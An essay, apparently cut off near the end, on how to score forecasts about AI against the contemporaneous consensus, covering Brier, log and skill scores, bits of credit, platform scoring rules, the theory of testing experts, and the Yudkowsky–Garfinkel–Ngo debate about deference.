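# Scoring AI Forecasters Against the Consensus of Their Time

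## Outcome scores, reference forecasters and skill scores

Someone's forecasts about artificial intelligence can be judged by how close they came to what happened, or by how much closer they came than a reference forecaster's on the same questions. The reference forecaster may be a person, a group or a simple rule. For forecasts about AI, the reference of most interest is the contemporaneous consensus, meaning what informed people believed about a question on the date of the forecast, stated as a probability or a range. The two methods often give different results, because a person can be right about something that nearly everyone expected, or far from the outcome but still much closer than everyone else.

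The issue came up in a 2021 online discussion about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects that period to begin abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects smooth growth that eventually reaches an extreme. During the discussion, Yudkowsky brought up his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and wrote that "I claim that I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", judging by how history had gone since. ("FOOM" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the Hanson debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates, and treats Christiano as Hanson's successor on the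 gradualist side.

Yudkowsky also named two other people who had made "correct bold predictions in this field". He credited Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, with predicting "that deep learning would work at all" and that Go was within his reach, which Hassabis proved when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He credited Dario Amodei, who worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, with predicting that "brute-forcing stacking more layers" would produce those models when the approach might have stopped producing gains. Yudkowsky added that his own early judgments about the importance of artificial general intelligence had held up better than those of most early effective altruists.

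Christiano answered that if he and Yudkowsky agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky should not point out in five years how much the world looked as he had said. A commenter was blunter: "Log score or it didn't happen." Whether the claims hold depends on what people believed at the time about Go, deep learning and takeoff. But both complaints also depend on some arithmetic, most of which is older than AI.

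### The Brier score and the log score

An outcome score measures how close a forecast came to what happened, with no comparison to other forecasters. The best-known one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring rules of his day tempted forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to score the squared error. For n yes/no questions, with pᵢ the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

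Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, including "no", so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and every yes/no score is twice as large as under the formula above. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* uses this original scale, on which a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 instead of 0.09. The factor of two cancels in a ratio of two Brier scores on the same scale, but it makes comparisons of raw scores misleading when the sources use different scales.

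The log score is simpler still. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(probability given to the outcome)

A higher log score is better, and the maximum is 0, for someone who gave the outcome 100%. Brier scores and log scores are both proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring forecasters by the probability they put on the outcome. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, applies that rule to the question of whether a fair die will come up six. Someone who knows the chance is about 17% averages 0.72 points by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. With the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

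The Brier score and the log score differ sharply near 0% and 100%. By Metaculus's calculation, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The Brier score hardly changes in either case. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. Anyone who scores old remarks about AI has to set similar limits, because people often said computers would "never" do something, and few of them would have bet as if the probability were exactly 0%.

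### How meteorologists came to need a reference

Neither score reflects how hard the questions were. Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. He had divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and declared each of them, usually twice a day, favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct, according to the figures reconstructed in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996).

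Two months later the same journal published a reply by G. K. Gilbert. Because tornadoes are rare, somebody who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times, and a tornado followed in 28 of those cases. Another 23 tornadoes came when he had forecast none. Gilbert reasoned that if Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) would have been right by luck. He removed these lucky hits from the count and got a "ratio of success" of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined an infallible forecaster making some of the predictions and a random guesser making the rest, and asked what share the infallible forecaster would have to make to reproduce Finley's results. His answer was 0.523. Within half a year, Finley's one set of forecasts had received scores of 97%, 22% and 52%.

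Later forecasters settled on a standard form for such corrections, the skill score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, which follows a definition by Murphy and Daan from 1985, describes it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, taken as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would have brought. In symbols that is (S − R) / (P − R), where S is the forecaster's score, R the reference's score and P the score of a perfect forecast. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the fraction shrinks to:

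Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means the forecaster scored the same as the reference, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

Finley's own data show how much hangs on the choice. For flat yes/no forecasts the Brier score is just the fraction that were wrong. Finley was wrong 95 times and the man who always says "no tornado" is wrong 51 times, so Finley's skill against him is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86. A guesser who hands out 100 warnings at random would be wrong about 147 times, and against that reference Finley's skill is +0.36. The sign itself flips. (The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived the second figure in 1888, and declined to claim that it had any scientific value.)

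Both numbers arguably understate Finley's skill, for a reason that matters to anyone who made AI forecasts in plain words. His forecasts were informative, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and under 1% of his all-clears, but he scored badly because he had to round 28% up to "tornado". If he had stated those two frequencies as probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for a reference that always gives the overall tornado rate of 1.8%. His skill score would then have been 0.14. This calculation overstates his skill a little, because he could not have known the frequencies in advance, but it shows him beating a fixed rule instead of losing to one.

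### Climatology, persistence and common knowledge

The reference in weather forecasting is normally a rule that takes no expertise to apply. Climatology gives the long-run frequency or average for that place and season, and persistence forecasts that the weather will stay as it is. The Glossary of Meteorology's *skill* entry names these two because neither requires any analysis of current weather patterns. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, treats a weighted mix of the two as another candidate. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, adds that the forecaster and the reference must forecast the same set of cases. This condition is hard to meet outside meteorology.

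Sanders (1963) gave the climatological version its usual form by applying the Brier score to a forecaster and to a climatological control, then expressing the difference as a percentage of the control's score. The US National Weather Service later used a slightly modified Brier score that *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) traces to that paper. Sanders tried his measure on instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even the inexperienced ones beat climatology, except on events that happen very rarely or nearly always. He also found that the average judgment of two or more forecasters of similar experience was more skilful than the best single forecaster. A group consensus is therefore a much harder reference to beat than climatology.

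AI has no equivalent of climatology, since nobody has a table of how often machines master a game like Go in a given year. Forecasts about AI can instead be compared with other people's beliefs, an approach that appears in the weather literature almost from the start. H. H. Clayton, whom Murphy quotes at length, wrote in 1889 that forecasts have value only so far as they do better than "stating well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". Two years later he asked how much a forecast adds to what "the average man" can already read from the sky. In 1890 Nichols, writing on the economics of forecasting, proposed comparing the gains of people who act on official forecasts with the gains of people who act on popular weather lore, which is in effect the consensus of the time.

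Clayton also spotted a flaw in Gilbert's arithmetic that any historical scoring can repeat. Gilbert had calculated what chance would achieve from the number of tornadoes in the months under test, which nobody knew when the forecasts were issued. Clayton wanted him to use the frequency from earlier years. A small example from Brier shows how much the choice can matter. Ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten days, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, which scores 0.42. But a forecaster relying on old records might have used a climatological figure of 20%, which scores 0.44. Skill is 0.55 against the reference with hindsight and 0.57 against the one available at the time. The gap is trivial here, but it may not be when the reference is a belief about whether deep learning would work and the person reconstructing it already knows the answer.

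### Bits of credit, and what the platforms use

For log scores the natural comparison is a difference, which is the same thing as the logarithm of a ratio:

Bits of credit = log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and q is the probability the reference gave to it. One bit means that the forecaster thought the outcome twice as likely as the reference did, two bits four times as likely, and minus one bit half as likely. If both gave the same probability, the credit is zero, even if the forecast looks impressive in hindsight. Bits add up across questions. If a spectator starts out trusting the forecaster and the reference equally, then after a total of one bit they should trust the forecaster's probabilities over the reference's by two to one.

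Forecasting platforms developed similar measures. Good Judgment Open ranks people by a Relative Brier Score, which takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question, subtracts the crowd's median daily score, and multiplies the result by the share of days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Because the score uses a difference rather than a ratio, scoring 0.50 against a crowd's 0.60 counts the same as scoring 0.01 against a crowd's 0.11, though the second removes nearly all of the crowd's error.

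Metaculus has tried several references. Its Baseline score compares a forecaster with a flat 50%. An older copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the earlier Relative score as log₂(p) − log₂(m), where m is the median of everyone else's predictions. This equals bits of credit with the crowd's median as the reference. The Peer score, which began to replace the Relative score in late 2023, is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and every other forecaster's. This equals 100 × (ln p − ln g), where g is the geometric mean of the other predictions. The Peer scores on any question sum to zero.

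The reasons for the change are instructive. In its notes on the new system, Metaculus says that the community median is so hard to beat that most people had negative Relative scores, and many found that demoralizing. The Peer score sets an easier test, since the geometric mean is usually a worse forecast than the median, and the median itself ends up with a positive Peer score. Someone who reports having beaten "the crowd" on Metaculus may therefore mean either of two things, and the harder one is rarer. Good Judgment Open has a similar wrinkle. The consensus line on its graphs is the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, while its scoring uses the median of all of them, so a user can beat the line on the screen and still get a bad score. (*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) looks at a separate difficulty, the behaviour that relative scores encourage.)

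Both platforms also average scores over the whole life of a question, to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date. Years-old claims about AI can seldom be scored this way, because a talk or an essay records one opinion on one day. The closest platform equivalent is Metaculus's spot score, which counts only the prediction standing at a specified moment. The reference forecast then has to come from the same moment.

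### Three questions, worked through

Suppose that at the start of some year, informed people give a 95% chance that sales of AI chips will grow, a 20% chance that a program will beat the world champion at a certain game, and a 10% chance that a driverless taxi service will open in a certain city. By the end of the year, chip sales have grown, the program has won, and the taxi service has not opened.

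Ann copied the consensus on all three. Metaculus once explained its tournament scoring using a simple bot that, like Ann, copied the community median, but made no forecasts while the median was hidden. Ben agreed with the consensus about the chips but gave the game 60% and the taxis 40%.

| Question | Happened? | Consensus and Ann | Ben | Squared error, Ann | Squared error, Ben | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
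| Chip sales | yes | 95% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Game | yes | 20% | 60% | 0.6400 | 0.1600 | +1.58 |
| Taxis | no | 10% | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | −0.58 |
| All three | | | | mean 0.2175 | mean 0.1075 | sum +1.00 |

Ann and the consensus both have a Brier score of 0.2175, so her skill score is zero. Ben's Brier score is 0.1075, which gives him a skill score of 1 − 0.1075/0.2175, or about 0.51, meaning that he removed about half of the consensus's error. On the game, he gave the actual outcome three times the probability that the consensus did, so he gains log₂(60/20) = 1.58 bits. On the taxis, he gave the actual outcome, "no", 60% and the consensus gave it 90%, so he loses 0.58 bits. Overall, he is one bit ahead. He would also beat the consensus under the platforms' scoring rules. If the consensus were the crowd's median and all forecasts stood for the whole year, his Relative Brier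 Scores on Good Judgment Open would sum to −0.66. If every other forecaster matched the consensus exactly, his Metaculus Peer scores would sum to +69.

A third forecaster, Cara, answers only questions like the one about chip sales. She says 95%, the event happens, and her Brier score is 0.0025. Ben's is 43 times as large. Cara has the best raw Brier score of the three, but her forecast only repeated what everybody already believed, so her skill score is zero and she gains zero bits over the consensus.

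Brier scores and log scores from different sets of questions therefore cannot be compared unless the sets are equally difficult. Cara scored well because she picked easy questions. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, makes the same distinction for weather forecasts: they may be more accurate in one place or season because the weather there is easier to forecast, and only the gain over a reference counts as skill. Using a fixed reference does not solve this problem. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, which compares everyone with a forecast of 50%, Cara still averages +93, Ben +48 and Ann +15.

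A single base rate for all the questions is no better as a reference. Suppose half the events on a long list have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance, and everybody in the field knows which are which. About half of the events will happen, so an analyst might use 50% as the reference forecast for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Anyone who repeats the common knowledge scores 0.0475, for a skill score of 0.81, and so appears highly skilled without knowing more than anyone else in the field. The reference must include a separate forecast for each question, based on what informed people knew.

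If the program had lost its match, Ben's Brier score would have been 0.174 and the consensus's only 0.0175, giving him a skill score of about −9. His score in bits would have been −1.58. The skill score changes so much because its denominator is the reference's error, which on a short list may depend on one surprising event. Skill scores are also unreliable when calculated question by question. Ben's is 0.75 on the game alone and −15 on the taxis alone, and the average of such numbers is meaningless. Skill scores should be calculated from pooled totals over many questions. Most claims of credit in AI involve only a handful of famous forecasts, and bits are easier to handle for those.

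Ben's single score of +1.58 doesn't show whether his bold forecast was better than the consensus, because he could have won whether the true chance was 20% or 60%. If it was 20%, matching the consensus, a forecaster who says 60% on many such questions gains 1.58 bits one time in five and loses a full bit the other four times, for an average loss of about half a bit per question. If it was 60%, the same forecast gains about half a bit on average.

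The formula for bits also gives a maximum score for people who never stated a probability. Since p cannot exceed 1, the most anyone can earn on a question is log₂(1/q), which depends only on the reference probability. If informed people gave an event 95%, nobody can earn more than 0.07 bits for having foreseen it. The limit is 1 bit at 50%, 2.3 bits at 20% and 5.6 bits at 2%. Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to the predictions for which he credited Hassabis and Amodei. Someone could still try to recover the probabilities that informed people gave at the time to a machine winning at Go and to bigger networks continuing to improve, and these would set the maximum score for each prediction.

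## Should credit depend on beating the consensus?

Someone about to act on a forecast has no obvious reason to care who else believed it. If a company orders machinery because a forecaster gave a 95% chance that chip sales would grow, and they do grow, the company makes the same money whether the forecaster was alone in that view or repeated what everybody knew. A forecaster does nothing wrong by agreeing with a correct majority, but the majority's opinion matters once the company asks why it paid this forecaster in particular.

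### Judging by outcomes alone

The Brier score measures the avoidable losses of people who act on a forecaster's probabilities, regardless of what anybody else believed. Suppose an event would cost an unprotected owner 1 unit, protection costs a fraction c of that, and the owner buys it whenever the stated probability p is higher than c. If the event happens and c was above p, the owner went unprotected and lost 1 − c more than necessary. If it doesn't happen and c was below p, the owner wasted c. Averaged over every value of c from 0 to 1, the avoidable loss is (1 − p)²/2 when the event happens and p²/2 when it doesn't, which is half the squared error either way. On the three questions about chips, the game and taxis, the average avoidable loss per question would be 0.109 for an owner who followed the consensus and 0.054 for one who followed Ben.

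The reference also makes no difference to a choice between advisers who answered the same questions. Dividing everyone's Brier score by the same number, or subtracting the same log score from everyone's, leaves the order unchanged. Ben beats Ann on raw scores, so he beats her on skill too. The reference matters only when people have answered different questions, as Cara did, or when someone wants to know whether a forecaster adds anything useful to what everyone already believes.

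Judging people by outcomes requires a record that someone can score. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 post by the user Jotto999 on the discussion site LessWrong, lists four requirements for such a record. Forecasters must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or a flattering selection. Jotto999 compared people who skip these steps to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

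Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky, who had mocked the Metaculus forecasts of advanced AI for moving in "excruciatingly predictable" directions but had not posted any forecasts of his own. Jotto999 considered Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson a post-hoc opinion. Yudkowsky said he held back because he feared that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 replied that practice improves verbal probabilities, and that people who do well on three-year questions about AI at least have a better chance on thirty-year ones than people who have never tested themselves.

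None of the four requirements mentions other forecasters, so Cara could satisfy them all with three hundred predictions that were almost certain to come true. But Jotto999's complaint was that Yudkowsky had claimed to be more accurate than Metaculus's users, and the proposed remedy, a public Metaculus profile, would have let anyone make the comparison. The requirements work best as conditions for any scoring, relative or absolute. They are also very demanding, since most of what people said about AI before about 2015, whether right or wrong, fails at least one.

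### Risky predictions and background knowledge

The case for relative credit is older than forecasting platforms. Karl Popper was bothered by theories, Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis among them, whose followers could explain any event once it had happened, much as the pundit can explain any market. "Confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions", he wrote in 1963, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes. A prediction is risky in his sense if people who had never heard of the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. Put into probabilities, this means comparing the chance that the theory gives an event with the chance that background knowledge gives it, which is the ratio inside the formula for bits of credit. (Popper himself denied that any number of successes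 could make a theory probable, so treating bits as a measure of trust goes further than he would have.)

Popper was writing about theories. Patrick Maher extended the point to people in 1988 with a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. One man watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out as he wrote. Both predict heads for the hundredth toss, but nearly everyone would trust the second man more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so small that he almost certainly has a reliable method, even if such methods are extremely rare.

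Suppose the second man had copied his list from a notice on the wall that everyone in the room had read. His 99 successes would still be remarkable, and his hundredth prediction would still deserve trust, but the credit would go to whoever wrote the notice. Similarly, Ann's forecasts show how good the consensus is, but not how well Ann could forecast without it.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that successful prediction carries special weight. Mill thought it served to "impress the ignorant vulgar". Keynes called its virtue "altogether imaginary", because a hypothesis gets its support from the earlier reasons for it together with the evidence, and a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. If Keynes is right, a reader who can check a forecaster's reasoning about AI doesn't need to know when the forecast was made or what the consensus was. That seems correct,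 but most people can't check reasoning about the future of AI, or can't do it well, and records of success are useful to them.

In *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974), the philosopher Alan Musgrave asked which background knowledge should count, and Worrall (2006) reviews his options in *Theory-Confirmation and History*. Musgrave's test case was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about and Newtonian physics failed to explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure. If the background includes everything known when Einstein proposed the theory, then the orbit doesn't support it, which few physicists would accept. If the background includes only the facts Einstein used to build the theory, then the orbit does support it, because he hadn't used that fact. But two scientists who reached the same theory by different routes would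 then have different amounts of evidence for it, which Musgrave found absurd. He preferred to use the theory's most plausible current rival as the background, so the orbit supports relativity because Newtonian physics, the rival, got it wrong.

If we treat the consensus as a forecaster's rival, Musgrave's preferred rule is close to scoring in bits. Worrall found a flaw in the rule that also applies to such scoring. Relativity and Newtonian physics both correctly give the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift caused by the wobble of the Earth's axis. By Musgrave's rule, this fact supports neither theory. Newtonian physics would have lost support it had in 1900 just because Einstein later published a theory that also fits the fact. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories but doesn't help physicists choose between them.

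A forecast that everyone shared can therefore tell us something about the forecaster, despite the usual slogan that it can't. Cara's 95% on chip sales earned her no bits, but it was some evidence that both she and the forecasters who made up the consensus understood the chip market. She also avoided a loss, since someone who had given chip sales a 30% chance would have ended up 1.66 bits behind.

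### Testing one expert and comparing two

Economists and statisticians have reached a stronger argument for comparison by asking whether any test can tell a knowledgeable forecaster from an ignorant one. Suppose an examiner passes everyone with a Brier score of 0.25 or lower, with a small allowance for bad luck. She has to be that lenient because an expert who knows that the events are fair coin tosses, which is all anyone could know about them, can do no better than 0.25. But someone who knows nothing can also score exactly 0.25 by saying 50% every time. If the examiner lowers the threshold to 0.20, she fails the expert too.

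More elaborate tests have the same problem. A popular one is calibration, which checks whether things the forecaster called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 2003, Sandroni extended the result to any test that runs for a fixed number of periods and that a true expert can count on passing. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* lists nine papers with similar results.

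The reasoning behind the general result takes four steps.

1. The examiner announces a test that anyone who knows the true probabilities will pass with, say, 95% certainty, whatever those probabilities are.
2. Treat the test as a game in which Nature picks the probabilities and the ignorant forecaster tries to pass. Nature may pick at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between a climate with 90% rainy days and one with 10%.
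3. If the forecaster knew how Nature was picking, he could average over the possibilities. He would say 50% on the first day and adjust as the rain came or failed to come. These averaged forecasts are the correct probabilities for the whole procedure, coin toss included, so he would pass with 95% certainty.
4. He doesn't know how Nature is picking. But by von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, including random ones, he also has one random strategy of his own that does as well against all of them. The ignorant forecaster uses that strategy and passes.

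These results assume a forecaster who knows the test in advance and builds his forecasts to pass it. Nobody who wrote an essay about AI in 2008 was doing that, so the theorems are no reason to suspect old forecasts of being rigged, but they do limit what a pass can prove. The economist Colin Stewart points out that the impossibility depends on requiring a true expert to pass no matter what the true process is. If the examiner has her own beliefs about which processes are likely, and accepts what she believes is a small chance of failing a true expert, effective tests generally exist. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, get a working test by allowing experts only theories simple enough to learn from data. Both approaches require the examiner to make some assumptions about the world.

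In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that a simple reputation test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The examiner keeps a running ratio of the probabilities the two experts assigned to the observed outcomes and backs whoever is ahead, which is the same as adding up bits of credit.

The ratio works because an ignorant expert can't expect to gain on an informed one. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, the informed expert says so, and the ignorant one says 20%. If the event happens, the ignorant expert's standing relative to the informed one is multiplied by 20/60, or ⅓. If it doesn't, the multiplier is 80/40, or 2. The average multiplier is 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × 2 = 1, and it is 1 for any other pair of numbers too. A quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching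 20, so an ignorant expert will rarely gain a large lead. The averaging trick from the third step fails here. In the example of the two climates, the ignorant forecaster says 50% on the first day, but his rival, who knows how Nature's coin landed, says 90% or 10% and gains about half a bit on average.

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, the examiner needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and can reach any desired level of certainty within a fixed time. She also doesn't need "counterfactual" predictions, meaning what an expert would have forecast if events had gone differently. This helps with old records, which seldom contain any. The test's assumptions fit AI less well. One of the two experts must know the true probabilities, and nobody knows those for AlphaGo or for takeoff. The experts must also disagree, and the smaller the disagreement, the more questions the test requires.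 If the true probability is 60% and one expert says so while the other says 20%, it takes about eight questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first. If the other says 50%, it takes about 150. The records of the famous AI forecasters are too short to reveal a small edge over the consensus.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) relax the first of these assumptions by checking whether each expert is calibrated on the occasions when the other experts made particular forecasts. They show that several false experts cannot all manipulate a similar test at once, even with no true expert present. *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that an examiner who fails a lone expert has to get her probabilities from another expert or from her own intuition, and she may have tested neither. Anyone who must act is therefore already choosing another forecaster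 when they reject one.

### Credit for new ideas

Every kind of score leaves out people whose main contribution was to raise a question nobody else was asking. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Using examples he described as cherry-picked, he argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk no more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about it for a long time. Deferring to someone means giving weight to a belief because that person holds it, apart from their arguments for it. By then Yudkowsky was putting the chance that AI would kill everyone at close to 100%, while Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits.

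Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also thought that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, called this conclusion "transparently false". He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He argued that most people who lack embarrassing misses do so because they never made a big claim. Ngo added that hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an outcome as more expected than it was, makes it hard to see how much worse other people would have done at inventing the arguments for AI risk.

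Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions, whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He readily said yes to the first. In later reflections on the discussion, he added that the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid came from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and one way to be early is to be too confident. He still thought that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, other things being equal. He also conceded that he had under-argued his overall claim about Yudkowsky, and said that in a second version he would either drop it or defend it properly.

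Ngo replied that probabilities matter less than Garfinkel supposed. He thought deference was mostly useful for deciding which ideas and arguments to take seriously. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought this was true for researchers but wrong for people who have to make decisions now. He gave the example of money for preventing engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, then preventing extinction by pandemic makes a difference in one future out of 10,000. At Shah's own figure, below 50%, it makes a difference in more than half of them, so the work is at least 5,000 times as valuable. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, but even then the factor is more than ten.

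Ngo considered an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and everyone else 10%. He halved the 90% to correct for overconfidence, then gave the result 30% of the weight and everyone else's estimate 70%. This gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.205, which is only about twice everyone else's estimate of 0.1. Shah objected that by this reasoning no project could ever look more than about ten times as valuable as one that its critics prefer, and that charities clearly do differ by more than that. Shah's objection seems right, because Ngo's calculation includes the chance that Yudkowsky is right but not how much is at stake if he is. Ngo then moved to a different model, in which people divide money and effort between whole worldviews, but he and Shah never fully agreed about how sensitive that model is to the weights.

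They were closer on how to set the weights. Shah said he wanted people to judge how reasonable Yudkowsky's stated beliefs were given what others thought at the time, not to calculate a Brier score for him. Ngo, who cared least in the discussion about scoring probabilities, sketched an ideal procedure that is almost exactly relative credit. Worldviews would start out ignorant and bet against each other on everything that has happened since, and a worldview's winnings would depend on how correct it was and how much it had disagreed with the rest. Ngo thought this far too complicated to carry out.

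Ngo also had a good argument against rewarding accuracy alone. A person's private view of a question can differ from the view they reach after taking everyone else's opinion into account, and the second is usually safer to publish. If people defer to whoever has the best outcome score, they will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the few who say something new will lose influence. If everyone deferred as Ann does, the consensus would not be worth copying.

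### Errors that everyone shared

Yudkowsky (2021) proposes that historical figures deserve credit for "doing better than their surroundings would suggest". In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he applies this standard to "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, who in 1999 gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI to transcend human abilities and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. When a character complains that the young man didn't even attach probabilities, the reply is that almost nobody did so in 1999.

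Under this standard, a forecaster loses no bits for an error the consensus shares. If both give 5% to something that then happens, the forecaster's score relative to the consensus is zero, even though the squared error is 0.9025 and anyone who acted on the forecast bore the full consequences. This is fair to the forecaster, and a historian would judge a doctor who bled his patients in 1800 the same way. But the doctor's agreement with his peers did not protect his patients, and people deciding whether to adopt a forecaster's probabilities today are in the patients' position.

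The standard should also penalize errors that contemporaries didn't share as heavily as it rewards successes they didn't share. Yudkowsky's 1999 essay, which Garfinkel quotes, guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and reported that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler was giving a rough estimate of 2013. Both expected it too early, and Yudkowsky's date was three years further off. But Garfinkel objected mainly to Yudkowsky's accompanying belief that the technology would cause human extinction by default. He regarded this belief as an extreme outlier, and if he is right, it counts heavily against Yudkowsky under the "surroundings" standard.

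### Three uses for a record

Outcomes, relative credit and originality look like competing answers because people use the word "credit" for three different decisions. An outcome score on the relevant kind of question helps people choose whose probabilities to adopt, and a comparison with the consensus helps them work out what a person adds to what they already believe. There is no good formula for deciding whose ideas deserve an hour of their time. The best evidence may be whether other people later adopted those ideas for good reasons, which can happen even when the forecasts attached to them failed.

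Ann's case shows that the first two decisions can differ. If the consensus is good, her probabilities are excellent to adopt, but anyone who already has the consensus can ignore her. The reverse can also happen. If the consensus gives 50% on each of ten questions, its Brier score is 0.25. Dee says 99% or 1% on every question and is on the right side of seven. Her Brier score is 0.294, so her skill score is −0.18, and she is ten bits behind the consensus. Adopting her probabilities as stated would be worse than giving 50% every time. But someone who averages each of her forecasts with the consensus gets a Brier score of 0.212, better than either alone. Dee has information that is missing from the consensus, but she is overconfident. Ngo took Yudkowsky to be this kind of forecaster when he proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the result substantial weight. Whether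 Yudkowsky resembles Dee depends on how often he was on the right side of his disagreements, which nobody in the discussion tried to count.

A person who scores worse than the consensus may therefore still add something to it. With enough forecasts, it is better to test whether mixing the person's numbers into the consensus improves it.

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, an influential early-2020s forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, has a similarly mixed record. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with correctly predicting that AI would keep improving as developers scaled up their systems, foreseeing the current boom, and introducing concepts such as "time horizons" that are now in common use. Events have mostly gone against contemporaries who challenged its assumptions. Its headline forecast put AGI around the 2050s. The essay calls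 that date no longer plausible and places most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The date hasn't come, so nobody can score it yet. But if the essay is right, researchers in the early 2020s were wise to take up the report's ideas, while planners were mistaken to copy its date.

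## Choosing whose beliefs to compare with

Yudkowsky's standard of doing better than one's surroundings doesn't specify who counts as the surroundings. In the comments under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was predicting events much better than "somebody". Jotto999 could only infer that this meant Metaculus users and people with views like Hanson's.

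An admirer and a critic can both score a forecast correctly and reach opposite verdicts by choosing different comparison groups. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, while the public gives it 10%, AI researchers in general give it 30%, and specialists in the subfield give it 50%. If the event happens, he scores log₂(30/10), or +1.58 bits, against the public, 0 against AI researchers in general, and −0.74 bits against the specialists.

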